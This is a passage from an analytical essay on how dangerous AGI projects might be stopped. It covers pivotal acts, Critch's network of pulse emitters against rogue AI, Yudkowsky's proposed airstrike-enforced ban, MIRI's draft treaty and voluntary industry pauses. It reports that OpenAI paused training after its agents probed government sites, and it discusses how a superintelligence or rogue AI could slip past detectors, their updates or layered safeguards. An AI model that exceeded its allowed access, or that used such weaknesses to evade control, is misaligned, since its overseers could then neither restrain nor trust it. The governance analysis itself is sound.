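Yudkowsky's argument supports them on this point. He would accept a gamble in a pivotal act that could give the average person about a 6% chance of dying. Although this is a one-time risk, it is more than 600 times Starr's yearly limit. Yudkowsky accepts it because he expects everyone to die otherwise. A general who expected defeat by China could reason the same way.

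The two versions also call for similar measures. Sears associated macrosecuritization with great powers agreeing to act together, and in Futerman's reading it usually involves mutual restraint. In a forced shutdown, by contrast, one side uses its supremacy to stop all the others. The pivotal-act version therefore combines the referent object of macrosecuritization, humanity, with a measure much more typical of national securitization. A government could adopt this version and change little except who gets to act, and its speeches could still be about humanity.

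In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that speaking for "humanity" is itself a securitizing move, and that it can disguise the interests of a dominant state or a global elite. People have often used the word to justify violence while leaving others out of it. Sears shared some of this worry and asked who gets to define humanity, and for what ends. The criticism means that a government's choice of words is poor evidence of whom it is trying to protect. It doesn't show that extinction is unlikely or that nobody can sincerely try to prevent it.

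A government's treatment of its own companies would be better evidence of what it fears. Suppose an American AGI failed its safety tests while a Chinese project was six months behind. Yudkowsky's argument would rule out switching on the American system, because an unaligned AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it. A government that mainly feared China would be tempted to call the tests too strict.

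Yet that government would also have a selfish reason to stop, because its own citizens would be among the dead. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. National security is supposed to ensure survival, so it fails on its own terms if it leads to a war that destroys civilization. He also thinks nuclear-armed states are reluctant to disarm, even though they know the danger, because they find their routines of deterrence reassuring. A state could become attached to leading in AI in the same way. Whether it stopped would then depend on how firmly its leaders believed that their own AGI might kill them.

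## Can dangerous AI projects be stopped without one actor acting alone?

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that even if somebody must stop the other AGI projects, it doesn't follow that the first group with an aligned AGI must do it. The usual premise is about what will happen if the leading group "allows" other projects to keep running. Critch would say "the world allows" instead, which includes legislatures, courts, chip makers and other AI companies. He would still want technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, but no single company would make all the judgement calls.

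Yudkowsky expects these institutions to fail, so the disagreement is partly about whether they would work. Some critics think it also comes from a habit of looking for single decisive acts, which makes other plans hard to notice.

### The wrong-way reduction

The commenter who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" called the idea a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. The commenter thought that finding one act to prevent everyone from building an unaligned AGI was harder than the messy problem of reducing the danger from AI, even though people can brainstorm crisp stories about such an act using nanomachines. As a test, the commenter challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

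The commenter also thought that drawing one sharp distinction tends to lead people to draw more. People first divide AI systems into strong ones, which could perform a pivotal act, and weak ones, which couldn't. They then divide the tools for studying AI into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones, and they stop discussing the cases in between.

The definition of a pivotal act also excludes gradual improvements. A participant in the discussion of Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gave the example of a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously in a year. Repeated each year on the developers not yet persuaded, it would on average persuade about 58% of all developers in five years. That would be a remarkable achievement, but a single unpersuaded developer could still build an unaligned AGI. Whether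 gradual gains are enough therefore depends on whether safety requires most developers to be careful or all of them.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI has no precedent, so the lack of earlier pivotal acts proves little. The defender also argued that the tidy problem only looks harder, because people have to face the drawbacks of a concrete plan but can stay hopeful about a vague one indefinitely. Another participant said that many vague plans sound somewhat helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them.

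It is reasonable to demand that a plan be sufficient as a whole, and a plan with many parts can meet that demand. Engineers, for example, calculate how often all of a power plant's safety layers will fail at once. If three independent layers each stop 90% of accidents, only one accident in a thousand gets through. But a superintelligence, unlike a leaking pipe, might look for a way past all three layers together. The layers would then no longer be independent, and the real figure could be much worse.

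The defender objected even more strongly to treating pivotal acts as shameful. Critch had said he wanted fewer ambiguous jokes about melting chip factories, because they could frighten people. The defender welcomed his interest in other routes, but argued that a stigma would leave humanity unprepared if a pivotal act turned out to be necessary. People who already believe one is necessary would keep quiet, and nobody would properly compare the options, some of which might be less destructive than melting GPUs. For example, thousands of fast-running copies of human researchers could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally, only where something dangerous was about to happen.

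A critic in the same exchange guessed that an act planned as a pivotal act had a 2–5% chance of being the solution. That is low, but it would justify studying the idea if doing so had no downsides. The critic also thought that on AI risk forums the stigma was instead against gentler proposals, which readers tend to dismiss as too optimistic, so both sides apparently felt that their own opinion was unwelcome.

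### Critch's distributed network

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, his term for reaching a decisive, safer outcome through the separate acts of many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of emitters uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

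Critch would call this network a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if some companies designed and built the emitters and several states each installed them on their own territory. He thinks the process would be safer, because the change would happen piece by piece, and easier, because it wouldn't cause the same racing and fear as one laboratory's secret plan. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination. He also admits the example needs much more detail, and asks readers to assume the finished network would work, since his subject is how people might build it.

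Yudkowsky did not accept that assumption. In his reply under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman security skills would have to rewrite the world's software. He also asked how the "global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wondered whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians, and if so, who would control the drones. Finally, he asked whether anyone could be sure that this government would stay friendly to its citizens.

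Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. Citing George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", he argued that a plan can sound less frightening just because it is vague. He said nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary than his own until Critch made it more specific.

Some of the questions are unfair to Critch, who never mentioned drones or a dictatorship. But the example, like his earlier call for emergency tools, leaves open who decides when to fire.

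Other readers tried to work out the engineering. One, who had worked on secure hardware and software, thought the emitters would probably still depend on explosives. Some designs do, although others use microwaves. This reader suggested replacing "pulse emitter" with "missile" to hear how the sentence sounded, and asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. The reader also sketched a design in which a cluster of computers inspects internet traffic and sends encrypted alerts to an isolated supervisor, and a person reviews each alert before anything fires. This system would be hard for an attacker to break into, but it could fail without an attack if its method of recognizing rogue AI was unreliable. The reader doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

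Another participant set out four possibilities:

- The detectors are imprecise and quick to fire, so they shut down everything.
- They are imprecise and slow to fire, so a rogue AI slips through.
- They are precise and nobody ever updates them, which means that the designers got a very hard task right the first time.
- They are precise because people keep updating them, which gives an AI a way in through the updates.

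Even precise detectors could do a lot of damage. If the network checked 10,000 data centres every hour and raised a false alarm only once in ten million checks, it would still wrongly flag a data centre about nine times a year. A human reviewer could catch most of these mistakes, but each review would give a fast-moving AI more time.

Distributing the work can change who authorizes the coercion, but it doesn't remove it. A state that installs emitters at home under its own laws is using a power it already has, and the owner of a data centre can challenge the law in court or vote against the government. In securitization theory's terms, each participating state has an audience that can reject the measure. But a country that refuses to take part leaves a gap, and the other countries must either accept it or close it by force. So a worldwide network probably couldn't be both voluntary and complete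 unless every government agreed.

A network built by many parties could also end up controlled by a few people. If one control room could fire every emitter, its staff would have much the same power as a group with the only AGI. Giving each country control of its own emitters would avoid this, but a government could then decline to fire on a company it favoured.

### Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban

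In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a different plan in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He thought six months was far too short, and that solving safety could very reasonably take at least 30 years. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

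In discussing enforcement, Yudkowsky was as frank as he had asked Critch to be. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the ban. He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

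Yudkowsky's appeal to governments is an almost pure case of macrosecuritization. He told them to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and to persuade China that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Unlike in *AGI Ruin*, he was addressing an audience that could act, and states would be the ones using force.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky for asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures would probably cause. The headline simplifies his position, since he asked governments to risk nuclear war, not to start one. Still, a reader who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone has good reason to find the trade-off alarming.

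In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant defended the article as a case for international treaties "with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further by proposing attacks on any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed. The second participant is right about the law. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Such a state would also keep the UN Charter's protection against force.

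A long ban could also do harm. One commenter argued that people who expect AGI to end ageing would see a 30-year ban as mass manslaughter, and estimated between 1.9 billion and 3.8 billion deaths. Suppose AGI would prevent all of these deaths if nobody banned it, and a ban would eliminate the risk of extinction. If extinction means eight billion deaths, the ban would save more lives than it lost if the risk was above about 24% on the lower estimate, or 48% on the higher one. Both assumptions are extreme, and counting future generations would favour the ban. But the calculation shows why someone who puts the risk at 1% might resist a measure that seems obvious to Yudkowsky.

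### MIRI's draft agreement

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat, which is a claim about winning over an audience. One politician quoted there said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe". Such a rule would bind both countries equally. Two months after the book appeared, MIRI's governance team published a detailed version of such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

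The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The plan therefore aims to bring in nearly every country.

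The main limits cap the number of arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of Nvidia GPU, outside a monitored facility. At about half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would need roughly four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22.

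Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third. After two years, a developer within the limit could build a system that would take about nine times as much computing today. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI, on training methods that escape monitoring, and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The draft would still allow medical AI, self-driving cars and existing chatbots.

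The preamble names "the development of artificial superintelligence" as the danger, not any country or company. Elsewhere the report names two "threat actors": countries outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects inside it. A developer would count as a threat actor for doing something the agreement prohibits, not for competing with the leading developer. This answers one complaint about forced shutdowns, since the leading developer would have to obey the same limits as everyone else.

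The procedure also gives the accused a chance to respond. A technical body would inspect declared facilities, compare their electricity use with their reported work, and rerun some of that work to check the reports. If it couldn't be confident that the chips were doing nothing forbidden, their owner would have to switch them off. The owner therefore carries the burden of proof, but can meet it. Inspectors might also equip chips with a remote off switch that the council could use if it couldn't verify compliance, so owners would in effect agree in advance to a forced shutdown.

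Countries that refused to join would first face restrictions on buying AI chips and chip-making equipment, then diplomatic pressure, sanctions or visa bans. If these failed, coalition members could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". According to the commentary, countries would have an incentive to join because members could own AI chips without "a protective response from other states". Yudkowsky's warning about vague language applies here too, since a reader could take these phrases to mean either a cyberattack or a bombing raid.

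| | Who counts as a threat | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced shutdown | Every rival AGI project | The first group with an aligned AGI | Destroy GPUs, or something on that scale |
| Critch's network | Any equipment that seems to run rogue AI | Not specified | Disable the equipment with a pulse |
| The 2023 article | Anyone training above the cap | Allied governments, using intelligence reports | Anything up to airstrikes, at some risk of nuclear war |
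| The 2025 draft | States and projects that evade the limits | A council led by the United States and China | Switch off monitored chips, impose sanctions, disrupt projects |

The draft would give two governments a great deal of power over the rest of the world. Smaller countries might see it as a deal between the two leading countries to preserve their position, although Scher and colleagues say the United States would lose its lead. If the two governments agreed, Security Council authorization would be more likely, though Russia, France or Britain could still veto it.

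Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the powers to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. That comparison favours the draft only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without it. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages.

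### Asking developers to slow down

Voluntary plans do not involve calling anyone a threat or threatening anyone. OpenAI made one in its charter of April 2018, seven months after Sutskever's email about an AGI dictatorship. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shared humanity's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

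OpenAI's assist clause is almost the reverse of a forced shutdown, because the trailing developer shuts down its own effort and gives the leader more time and staff for safety work. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify, and it has good commercial reasons to decide that none does. It has continued to compete with every other leading developer.

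A commenter on Yudkowsky's *TIME* article suggested that companies and governments make a promise that would be easier to keep, to pause only if a critical mass of others did too. Crowdfunding works similarly, as backers pay only if a project reaches its target. No laboratory would have to claim that pausing alone was a good idea, or fear being the only one to stop. But each signatory would still need a way to check on the others, and a company that never signed could carry on.

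Public calls for voluntary restraint grew in 2026. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

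The second step is harder because one company can't coordinate by itself, and competitors who agree to slow down may face antitrust problems. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons.

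OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). This shows that a leading developer will sometimes halt valuable work without being forced to. However, OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behaviour, and it kept the right to decide when to resume.

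On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Auditors could make later promises to slow down more believable, but they don't set the pace of development, and the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers. Amodei's first step has gone furthest so far, probably because each company can take it without falling behind its rivals.

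### Returning the issue to ordinary politics

Wæver would probably prefer most of these plans to a pivotal act, because they leave room for bargaining. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012), the political scientist Lene Hansen distinguished four forms of the desecuritization that Wæver recommended, and each has a possible counterpart here.

Stabilization means opponents accept rules that make their conflict less urgent without ending it, as the superpowers did during détente in the 1970s. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a small step of this kind. Replacement means one threat loses urgency because another takes its place. A government that stopped worrying about AGI because it was worrying about China would have desecuritized the technology without making anyone safer.

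Silencing means people stop talking about an issue in the language of security. A stigma against pivotal acts could have this effect. It might reduce fear among rival developers, but it wouldn't change the minds of people who think laboratories should shut each other down, and outsiders would find it harder to identify those people. Hansen's remaining form, rearticulation, requires people to deal with the underlying problem through politics. For AGI, that would mean making rules that prevent dangerous projects, so that nobody has a reason to attack them.

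Such rules can be strict without being extraordinary. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. Few people regard either arrangement as an emergency measure. Legislators could require inspectors at large data centres, set limits on training, and change both rules after hearing from the companies affected.

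Ordinary politics would also need a way to stop a project in time. If a regulator took two years to refuse permission and a developer could finish in one, people who feared extinction would again look for somebody willing to act first. The regulator would need advance notice of large training runs and the power to halt one while it investigated. It would have to treat developers differently according to their safety records, which isn't possible with a forced shutdown. Developers would need the right to appeal, and the people most afraid of AGI would have to accept losing some arguments about where to set the limits.

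Yudkowsky's supporters would find the last condition the hardest. Politics depends on people being able to try again after losing a vote, but these supporters think one wrong decision could kill everyone. A legislature can allow for this by setting limits well below the point at which experts expect danger, as the draft agreement does. It can't remove the worry entirely, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

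The draft suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agreed on which methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Even then, AI development might continue only in a project that the whole world could monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.
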